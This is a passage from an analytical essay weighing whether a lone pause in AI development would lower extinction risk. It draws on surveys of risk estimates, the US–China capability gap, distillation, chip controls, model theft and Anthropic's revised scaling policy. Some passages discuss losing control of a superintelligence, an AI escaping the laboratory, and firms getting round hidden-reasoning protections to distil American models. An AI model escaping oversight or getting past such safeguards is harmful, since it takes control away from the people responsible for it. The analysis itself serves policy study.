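The values of *h* in the table roughly match published estimates. The largest source is a series of surveys in which AI Impacts, a research group, questions people who have published at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the next round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median rose to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About a quarter of respondents gave 25 per cent or more and another quarter gave 1 per cent or less, according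 to the quartiles Hanania cites in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

The optimist's 5 per cent matches the median answer from 2023, and the moderate's 30 per cent would put them in the most worried quarter of the 2024 respondents. The pessimist's 95 per cent is close to Yudkowsky's figure, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.9 per cent.

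Professional forecasters have been much less worried. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median "superforecaster", a person with a strong record of predicting world events, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* The AI experts in the same tournament put it at 3 per cent. If someone used the superforecasters' figure for *h* and *v* and thought a pause would halve it, their break-even value would be about 0.21 with *x* at 0.3, hardly more than for a pause that nobody used.

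For the Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10 per cent if it progressed rapidly. Part of that gap reflects weaker AI, because in the slow scenario AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. The forecasts therefore don't isolate how much safer the same AI would be if a pause gave its developers more time.

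Current and former staff at AI companies have given some of the highest recent estimates of extinction risk. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The same essay cites an estimate of about 50 per cent, with no date, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

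Only Williams's figure is roughly the kind of estimate the model uses for *h*, the chance of losing control given that the leader builds a superintelligence in a race. Most published estimates also cover futures in which nobody builds one or governments step in. A reader of Hanania's article made this point, suggesting that some optimistic forecasters are counting on a ban or strict regulation. A person's *h* should then be higher than their public estimate. It would be circular to cite a low estimate that assumes restraint as proof that restraint is unnecessary.

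The estimates also refer to different events. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20 per cent chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", which need not mean extinction or loss of control. Amodei's figure includes deliberate misuse, so anyone who included all of it in *h* might count the same danger again under *x*.

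### Why the estimates are weak evidence

Survey answers depend on whom one asks and how. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and Portfolio notes that those at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because their employers now publish less. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer beforehand was around 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' median in 2023, although the audience was self-selected and the organisers had changed the question slightly. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, reporting the 2023 results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, found that the share of respondents who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38 to 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected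 to asking about extinction in this way at all.

Individual estimates are unstable too. Amadori and colleagues report that the estimate of Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, rose from 20 per cent in 2021 to 80 per cent in 2023. They put Geoffrey Hinton's estimate at 50 per cent, whereas The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* puts it at 10 to 20 per cent within thirty years. People may reasonably change their minds as AI improves, but swings of that size suggest that the estimates are based more on impressions than on measurement.

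*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that its authors republished in 2026, explains why the risk is so hard to measure. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no earlier superintelligences to help estimate the risk of losing control of one. Astronomers can partly calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop and how people will respond. The authors object to governments basing costly policies on numbers that nobody can justify to a sceptic. They do not object to forecasting in general, and one of them advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

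This is a good reason to distrust any precise break-even value. If the moderate lowered *h* from 0.30 to 0.20 and changed nothing else, the break-even value would drop from 0.53 to 0.37. But distrusting the numbers doesn't favour racing, because the case for racing depends on equally unmeasured beliefs about who would win, whether the rival would finish and how badly it would rule. *China won't win the AI race* says that one can build an argument for racing by choosing the parameters "somewhat carefully", and calls the result sloppy. Advocates of a pause could do the same. It is safer to try a range of values and see whether the answer changes.

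Asking AI systems for estimates doesn't solve the problem. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the survey question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10 per cent, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. These answers vary far less than human experts' do, but developers train such models on much of the same text, which may well include the surveys.

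Even a perfect estimate of *h* would leave most of the model's inputs unknown. None of these surveys gives separate figures for a leader and a rival, or for systems built before and after a pause, so the values of *v* and *h′* in the table are assumptions not based on published estimates.

### What the model leaves out

This model assumes that the rival's chance of losing control is the same whether the leader races or pauses. But a pause might make the rival more careful by easing the pressure on it, or less careful by giving it a chance to take the lead. If the moderate expected a pause to lower the rival's risk from 40 to 30 per cent, the break-even value would rise from 0.53 to about 0.62. If the moderate expected the risk to rise to 50 per cent instead, the break-even value would fall to about 0.47. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* uses similar inputs, including a chance of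 aligning the AI and separate payoffs for winning, losing and doom, but treats the race as a game in which each side's best choice depends on the other's.

The model also leaves out what happens after one side builds a superintelligence. A leader that won the race might be unable or unwilling to stop the rival from building a second one. If both sides built one and the moderate's risks of 30 and 40 per cent were independent, there would be a 58 per cent chance that at least one side lost control, and winning the race would be worth much less than the model assumes. The effect on a pause is harder to predict, because a leader that finished second would still have its own superintelligence.

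Finally, the model leaves out the danger of a coup at home because it assumes that the leader's victory is harmless whenever the leader keeps control. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute also worry about democratic decline. Their median estimate is a roughly 25 per cent chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

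One can include this danger by counting the leader's own rule as a harm too. If the moderate set that harm at 0.1, a third of the harm from the rival's rule, the break-even value would rise from 0.53 to 0.57. If the leader's rule would be just as bad as the rival's, the break-even value would be 0.73, the same as if *x* were 0. The last column of the table therefore also applies to people who fear a lasting monopoly but do not care who holds it.

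## Would the rival still get there, and how much later?

Applying these break-even values requires an estimate of *r*, the chance that the rival finishes before the pausing leader does. Evidence on China, the rival researchers have studied most, suggests that its developers would continue without the Americans but more slowly, since a good part of their progress comes from following American companies. Opponents of a one-sided pause tend to treat *r* as close to 1 because they assume the rival would advance at the same speed whether or not anyone was ahead of it.

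### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one index of capability, finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A seven-month gap means that the best Chinese model today does about as well as the best American model did seven months ago. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, this is different from how long China would need to reach today's frontier. Anyone planning a pause needs a forecast of that time, which depends on assumptions about chips, talent and how much AI itself helps researchers.

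Other measurements put China closer. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that two Chinese models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, NDTV reports. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated the gap at six to ten months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. But that lead is in test scores, and a few points can represent half a year of progress. When the Chinese company Moonshot claimed that its Kimi K3 model was comparable to the best American ones, a joint American and British government assessment put it closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in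 U.S.-China AI Competition*.

Most of these comparisons use model release dates. ChinaTalk estimates that this understates the American lead by about two months, since Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese developers rush theirs out. The gap may also be growing again. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that it could reach nine months.

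### What a follower gets from the leader

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the gap that matters for a pause is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. China would keep the homegrown part if American development stopped.

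The best-known way for a rival to follow a leading developer is distillation, in which a developer prompts one model and trains another on the answers. American companies now spend more than half their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems repeatedly and learns from its successes. Distillation is cheap because it copies the resulting skill without paying for those attempts. Helen Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that three Chinese firms had used over 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that by September Anthropic had counted over 180 million messages from five firms in five months.

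Methods spread too, even when nobody publishes them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* mentions gossip, researchers who change employers, and teams who reconstruct a breakthrough from partial public information. A small academic group came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Knowing that something is possible can be enough to make competitors work hard on it.

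A follower can also pay less for training material. Leading companies pay a premium for new data and for the simulated tasks on which models practise, but suppliers often sell the same material more widely a few months later at a much lower price, according to ChinaTalk. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would be quicker than any of this, because whoever has the weights has the model. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says that well-resourced state attackers can already steal weights and that AI companies cannot stop them.

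American rules have long barred Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, but not from renting them abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. According to IFP figures cited in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, rented computing power makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply of computing power, and smuggled chips make up another fifth.

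### How much of the progress is borrowed?

The most useful estimate, which ChinaTalk reports from IFP, starts from computing power. IFP calculates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much as their Chinese counterparts, even counting what the Chinese companies rent. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should put China about 13 months behind. IFP then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments distilling its own models, that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a gap of about 6.5 months, close to the one Epoch observes. ChinaTalk suspects that the other ways of following recover a little more time, and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow at all.

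A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings from an equal share, so on these figures each doubling of computing power is worth a little over three months. Distillation is then worth two doublings, which matches 80,000 Hours' comparison to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The starting ratio is less certain than it looks. The Institute for Progress's 2026 report on automating AI research puts the American compute advantage at roughly tenfold and the lead at about eight months, and cites an industry source's estimate that distillation is worth another seven months. National totals suggest a smaller ratio. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply at the equivalent of 2.8 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, out of about 20 million worldwide, and a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security puts the American share at about 74 per cent. Those figures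 imply a ratio of only about five to one. At three months per doubling, that would account for seven or eight months, which is the whole observed gap, with none left to attribute to distillation. The ratio between leading companies is probably the better guide, because individual companies build frontier models. Still, the 6.5 months depends on several rough estimates.

Some specialists think distillation matters less. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be (2026)* calls it an efficient way to give a model its first reasoning skills but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. It compares distillation to the American practice of paying human experts to write out their reasoning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds the effect of the campaigns Anthropic reported "very mixed" and hard to measure. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to changes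 in the model's design. Much of the opposing case relies on figures from Anthropic, which sells the product it accuses others of copying.

A recent crackdown on distillation offers a rough test of how much Chinese progress depends on American models. In August 2026 it emerged that a loophole let Chinese firms read the reasoning that American models are meant to keep hidden. Anthropic and OpenAI moved to close it and stepped up their detection of distillation campaigns. Anthropic says this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects attackers to find ways around it. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in which resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Coding is especially hard to protect, because a developer who uses Claude to edit files and run tests can see each action it takes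 and check whether the code works, even if the reasoning is hidden. If the Chinese lag still grows towards a year during 2027, that will support the larger estimates of how much progress is borrowed. But tighter chip controls took effect at about the same time, so it will be difficult to separate the two causes.

If the blockade works, an American pause would slow Chinese developers less, because they would already have lost access to American outputs. They would start further behind, but their progress would then depend mainly on their own resources, with or without a pause.

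### Slowing, withholding and stopping

ChinaTalk applies its estimate to the two milder measures: restricting the inputs to development and delaying releases. It expects the United States to lose a sizable part of its lead if inputs are restricted, but probably not all of it, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last. On IFP's figures, American companies that gave up half their computing power would eventually lose a little over three months. If they gave up three quarters, they would lose about 6.5 months, which is roughly all the lead they have left after distillation.

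Delaying releases also deprives the rival of new models to learn from. If learning from American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies delay release by six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models. The true gap between the two countries might then stay the same or even widen. However, the American companies would still be building the more powerful systems. Delaying their release could protect the public from misuse and give testers more time, but it would not stop a system from escaping the laboratory before release.

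A full halt differs from both because the leader stops advancing, so all of the rival's progress narrows the gap. When inputs are restricted, the leader still advances, so the gap narrows only by the difference between their speeds. A halt also stops the supply of better models for the rival to copy, which is the main reason to expect the rival to slow.

If the leader is seven months ahead and stops completely, a rival that keeps up its present speed would catch up in seven months. If the rival could manage only half that speed with nobody to copy, it would need 14 months.

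| Length of the leader's halt | Rival keeps full speed | Rival falls to half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Leader 1 month ahead | Leader 4 months ahead |
| 12 months | Leader 5 months behind | Leader 1 month ahead |
| 14 months | Leader 7 months behind | Level |
| 24 months | Leader 17 months behind | Leader 5 months behind |

America could therefore keep its lead after a short halt, but would lose it after a long one in either column. Half speed is an assumption, but not an unreasonable one. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin Feng cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who said its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power. That slowdown would result from losing chips, however, which a halt in America would not cause by itself.

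During a pause, the rival could also keep learning from every American model already on the market until it had roughly matched them. It would probably reach parity in seven to 14 months, and closer to 14 if the leader also withdrew its best models from sale.

### Falling behind is not yet losing

A rival that catches up with today's frontier would still have further to go to build a superintelligence. If superintelligence lies two years of normal American progress beyond the present frontier, a leader that pauses for two years and then resumes at its old speed would reach it in 48 months. The rival, seven months behind, has 31 months of progress to make. At half the normal American speed it would need 62 months, so it would pull ahead during the pause, but the leader would overtake it after resuming and finish first. At full speed the rival would need only 31 months and would finish 17 months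 before the leader. The rival would finish first at any speed above about 65 per cent of normal.

IFP estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 months behind if they relied on their own computing power. If that power keeps growing as fast as America's has, they would reach today's frontier in about 13 months without copying anyone. That is almost the same date as in the half-speed example, but here they would continue at full speed and finish after 37 months, well before a leader who had stopped for two years. On these assumptions, the leader would lose the race if it halted alone for more than 13 months.

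The main uncertainty is what happens after the rival catches up. If the pause slows the rival permanently, even a long pause would be fairly safe from it, but if the rival suffers only a one-off setback, only a short pause would be safe. AI that automates research would favour whoever has the better AI, so a rival that had passed the leader might accelerate instead of continuing at half speed. This would be harder for a rival with few chips, because automated research needs computing power both to run the AI researchers and to carry out their experiments.

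Chinese executives seem to take the difference seriously. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his staff in July that the company would stop using distillation, which he thinks can narrow the gap but hardly lets anyone overtake. He accepted that ByteDance would fall behind for a while. The company is trying to advance independently, which would make *r* less dependent on what Americans do.

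Qian finds that China's talent, electricity and data, which people often expect to make up for the missing leader, would not matter much during a slowdown. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Power stations cannot replace missing chips, and Chinese developers train on largely the same internet as everybody else. Efficiency gains could matter more. DeepSeek claimed to have trained the model that alarmed investors in January 2025 for $6 million. ChinaTalk replies that companies with more computing power can run more experiments and so should find more efficiency gains, and that American companies adopt the Chinese ones anyway. That argument is convincing while both sides are developing models, but during an American halt, Chinese efficiency gains would keep improving Chinese models while American companies had no new models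 to apply them to.

### Does China want to build a superintelligence?

A rival that is not trying to build a superintelligence is less likely to finish one. In testimony to the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution described Chinese national programmes to put AI into factories, hospitals, scientific research and government services. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) also objects that talk of a race obscures the two countries' different goals. Scott Alexander, at Astral Codex Ten, reads Chinese strategy as a "fast follow", in which Beijing would accept a lag of a year or two in models, work for a decade to catch up in chips, and try to win by using AI better in robots, drones and industry. He argues that people who expected superintelligence would not be so relaxed about coming second.

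Chinese companies have larger ambitions. At Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025, chief executive Eddie Wu presented a roadmap to artificial superintelligence that ends with self-improving systems. Alexander makes an exception for Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* recounts that in June 2026 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, promised a Chinese equivalent of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with alarming hacking skills, before the end of the year.

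Startups such as Z.ai must impress investors to survive, which gives their executives a reason to announce grand goals. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, and Wu has warned that Alibaba's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. To go beyond the frontier, a private company would probably need the state's money and chips. The lack of a government crash programme is therefore a reason to put *r* below 1, but it is a weak reason if the pause lasts several years, because a government could decide to start one sooner than it could build a chip industry.

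### Chips

A pausing country can also try to slow its rival, and it has the most leverage over computing power. China lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines and is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Even if Huawei's output were double the highest public estimates for 2025 and rose fivefold by 2027, its total computing power would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. CXMT, China's main hope for producing this memory, has begun making a type that Korean firms were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of the output is usable.

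Much of China's current supply of AI computing power thus depends on American decisions. The Institute for Progress (IFP) says that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but has only about ten times as much in use because of approved sales, smuggling, lax supervision of foreign chip factories and overseas rental. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If Washington closed these routes and also stopped distillation, IFP thinks the American lead could grow to more than two years in the best case. In November 2026 a new American rule began to restrict rental through large overseas data centres. Z.ai's next flagship model was already late by then, and one source told Reuters that the rule might delay it until 2027.

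Alexander's strongest argument at Astral Codex Ten that safety rules would not lose America the race is that they would barely reduce its lead in computing power. He estimated that America had ten times as much as China, which put it one or two years ahead. Safety testing might cost a company $25 million, while training a future flagship model would cost $25–75 billion. People at AI companies told him to allow ten times as much for staff, complexity and delay, so he assumed 1 per cent of training costs, with perhaps another 1 per cent for later rules. That would reduce the ratio from 10 to about 9.8, while selling China advanced chips could reduce it to about 2.

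IFP's later figures support the comparison. At three months per doubling, a fall in the compute advantage from 10 to 9.8 shortens the lead by about three days, while a fall to 2 shortens it by about seven months, which is the entire observed lead. But that lead is much shorter than the one or two years Alexander inferred from chips, because followers copy the leader. His arithmetic also covers only disclosure and testing. It doesn't show that a halt would have a similarly small effect, since a company that stops training makes no use of its compute advantage.

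A pause would put more strain on chip controls. American companies are now so short of computing power that they soon buy any chip China cannot. If they stopped training new models, some of that demand would disappear, and Nvidia would have a stronger motive to lobby for sales to China. The American government has already approved exports of the H200, one of Nvidia's better chips, although Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. If China bought as many as Washington would allow, its total computing power would rise by over 250 per cent, according to IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*. A government that paused but allowed these sales would lose most of its safety margin.

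The main objection to the controls is that they push China to replace American chips with its own. Harvard Kennedy School notes that domestic suppliers had less than 10 per cent of the Chinese market before 2022 and have nearly 50 per cent now. DeepSeek has also adapted its V4 model to Huawei's hardware. But market share is a poor guide to capacity, because domestic suppliers' share rises when a government keeps foreign products out, even if they make no more chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicted that domestic production would grow too slowly to matter by 2027. The objection is stronger against a pause that lasts into the 2030s, by which time China's ten-year plan for chips is supposed to have succeeded.

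### Theft and sabotage

Chip controls lose much of their value if a spy can copy the finished model, because the rival would catch up on the day of the theft and the estimates above would no longer apply. A pause doesn't reduce this danger and may increase it, since the most advanced model would sit in a data centre for a year or more while foreign intelligence services worked out how to steal it. The Institute for Progress recommends building facilities that could resist the best state hackers, and cites an estimate of $277–345 million for a full-sized one. The industry spends hundreds of billions on data centres, so a country serious about pausing would have no good excuse for not building such facilities.

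The most aggressive way to lower *r* is to threaten the rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang forecast that states would attack a rival's project, and argue that the prospect of sabotage would make each state hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. If they are right, a leader that pauses can still stop anyone who tries to go further.

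The analogy is weakest on timing. A nuclear power retaliates after an obvious attack, whereas a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds, on evidence of a research programme that may look much like ordinary commercial AI. Acting too early may start a war over a harmless project, but by the time there is proof it may be too late. The saboteur also needs to know where the rival's computers are and what they are doing. The Institute for Progress urges American intelligence agencies to develop this ability further with satellites, infrared sensors and records of chip sales, which suggests that they don't have enough of it yet. Sabotage also leaves the rival with its researchers, their knowledge and any copies of the model stored elsewhere, so it delays the rival by months and would have to be repeated.

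A long pause would make the leader's threat harder to carry out. Its best AI would stop improving while the rival acquired better tools for defending networks, so the cyberattacks least likely to start a war would be the first to lose their effect. As long as Chinese companies train their best models on chips rented abroad, Washington has the much safer option of getting the chips' owners to stop renting to them. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in Thailand.

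### A company that stops alone

Most of this reasoning fails if only one company pauses. Its nearest rivals are other American companies, and the gap between them is much shorter than seven months. In 2025 the favourite model among users of the programming tool Cursor changed nearly every month, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Export controls do not stop these rivals from buying the same chips, and researchers bored by the pause can go to work for them. The rivals also do not need to copy the paused company, because each is already near the frontier through its own work.

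Such a pause would barely slow Chinese developers either, because they could keep distilling the models of the American companies that continued. If Anthropic alone had paused in autumn 2026, the chance that some rival would build a superintelligence before it resumed would have been about as high as the chance that anyone could build one in that time. A company considering a pause should therefore use a much higher *r* than a government that can stop all its companies at once and block chip exports.

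## Does the danger depend on who builds it?

If a single company stops, a rival will probably finish building the AI, so the effect on risk depends heavily on how likely that rival is to lose control of it. Call this chance *v*, as before, and the leader's chance in a race *h*. Some people think every builder would be equally likely to lose control, so *v* equals *h*. Anthropic assumes, in its case for continuing, that a less careful developer would be more likely to lose control. A few people suspect that the Chinese state would be less likely to do so than American companies, because it has more to fear from an AI it cannot control.

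### If nobody knows how

Yudkowsky and Soares think a builder's good intentions make no difference: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." On the website of If Anyone Builds It, they argue that carefulness would not help much either. Engineers normally learn to solve a problem of this kind by a lot of trial and error, but the first serious error with a superintelligence would leave nobody alive to try again. Engineers also lack the theory that would tell them what to be careful about. The operators at Chernobyl neglected careful safety manuals for a reactor that physicists understood, but AI developers don't even have such manuals.

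Yudkowsky and Soares have a strong case that a developer's good intentions don't make a system safe by themselves, since those intentions affect the system only through how it is trained. Their claim that care makes no difference either is more disputable. Developers differ in how long they test a model, how closely they monitor it inside the company and how much of their own research they hand over to it. These differences would be irrelevant only if the chance of keeping control were close to zero whatever anyone did, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Someone who puts the risk at 30 per cent has to allow that it might be 40 per cent with a hurried developer.

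Equally ignorant developers could still differ in their willingness to stop. One persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares would not build superintelligent AI, while one who dismissed their argument would go ahead.

If every builder would fail to make AI safe, a party that stops alone gains only time. That time is worth having if governments use it to agree on a general halt or if researchers use it to find a different method.

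### A careful company among careless ones

Anthropic once promised to stop if it could not make its models safe enough, but it has since withdrawn the promise. It made the promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules. If a model came close to a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have the matching safeguards ready or pause training and release. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

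Anthropic's promise always allowed exceptions. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, broadened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to. It would then have to admit how dangerous AI had become, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

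The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February and was last revised in July, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer commits itself to the second list, because the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

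In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and a separate trust must approve the decision. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments".

Anthropic still commits to delaying in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could argue strongly that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer had a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic would delay until it matched them. Since April it has also said that it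 might pause in other circumstances.

The first commitment resembles Aschenbrenner's advice to spend part of a lead on safety. But American companies are so close that Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence of being well ahead. The second commitment requires strong evidence about the safety of every relevant competitor. Neither applies to a close race with a careless rival, the case that worries people most.

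Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it partly because he thinks a company should not commit to stopping under conditions it cannot describe well in advance. The old policy implied that Anthropic would one day have to protect its models from the best state hackers, perhaps within two years, and he saw no way to do that without pausing, possibly for years. Anthropic (2026) cites a RAND study that calls the highest grade of such security "currently not possible". The threat of a pause also distorted judgement. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic had a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration would have such serious consequences.

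Karnofsky also expects a lone pause to fail as a warning. He argues that in the present political climate it would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors hire staff and raise money. He also thinks a company in the lead is better placed to propose a truce than one that has dropped out. He accepts that stopping alone might be right in some circumstances, which he has listed in a private document, but he doubts that anyone can turn them into a reliable rule.

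The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that Anthropic did better to withdraw the promise openly than to break it later, but thinks the company broke faith with people who had relied on it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had once rebuked a critic for missing the conditions for a pause, calling them "very clear". His larger complaint is that the new reasoning can excuse almost any risk, since a developer can nearly always point to somebody worse. The old policy let Anthropic relax only when another company had reached the threshold or was about to, so that Anthropic would add little to the danger, whereas now Anthropic may reach the threshold first.

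Anthropic's argument combines two claims that need separate support. The first is that the frontier becomes less safe when a careful company leaves it. A company that stops does not lower anyone else's safeguards, though the others may lose an example they had followed. They also lose a competitor, which gives them slightly less reason to hurry. The second claim is that a careful company makes the frontier safer by staying. That depends on whether it behaves differently from the company that would replace it. If it has to match a careless rival's speed, its only safety advantage is the extra care it can fit into the rival's timetable.

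Other companies have since used the same reasoning. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause alone near a danger threshold, some of them citing competitors. Its expert reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index does not establish that Anthropic's revision caused the others. But if each of the four must continue because the other three do, the argument no longer distinguishes a careful company from the rest.

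Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came around to it, partly because they had never thought Anthropic would pause. They still see a real drawback, because a pause would have been a credible signal that a developer considered its own product dangerous. A published report that reaches the same conclusion while justifying release will alarm people less.

### How much do developers differ?

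The July index is the broadest recent comparison of American and Chinese practice. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The American company xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the European company Mistral failed. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Anthropic scored 2.66, xAI 0.65 and DeepSeek 0.47, on a scale where an A is worth 4. Two Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, ranked above xAI.

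The gap between the best and worst American companies is nearly as large as the gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek, so nationality is a poor guide to how careful a company is. If an American company refuses to pause because its nearest competitor is careless, that competitor may also be American. The rankings can also change quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI ranked fourth in the previous edition, from December 2025, ahead of Meta and all three Chinese companies. Half a year later it ranked seventh.

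These grades give little direct evidence about *v* and *h*. Companies score higher for published plans, outside testing, whistleblower protection and much else that may have no effect on a superintelligence. In existential safety, the category closest to loss of control, no company did better than a C−, and most got a D or worse. The institute is also not neutral, since it campaigns for a ban on building superintelligence, and the panel includes David Krueger, who wants a pause. The panel also includes the dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing.

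The three Chinese companies have published no safety framework, and the reviewers thought their marks mostly reflected Chinese regulation. The reviewers called the habit of leaving safety to the government "complete passivity". Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a large AI conference in Shanghai, finds that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a legal obligation and seldom as their own research problem. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul had fulfilled them by 2025, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy. DeepSeek did not join a second round of domestic commitments.

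There are exceptions, such as the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which has published a plan for managing frontier risks and its own test results. But Concordia AI, which tests frontier models independently, reported in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

Several people told Asia Society that American chip restrictions increase the danger, because developers short of computing power have less to spare for testing. These people have an interest in looser restrictions, but the effect is plausible. Restrictions that keep a rival from finishing an advanced system during a pause may therefore raise the chance that the rival loses control of the system if it does finish.

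### A state that fears losing power

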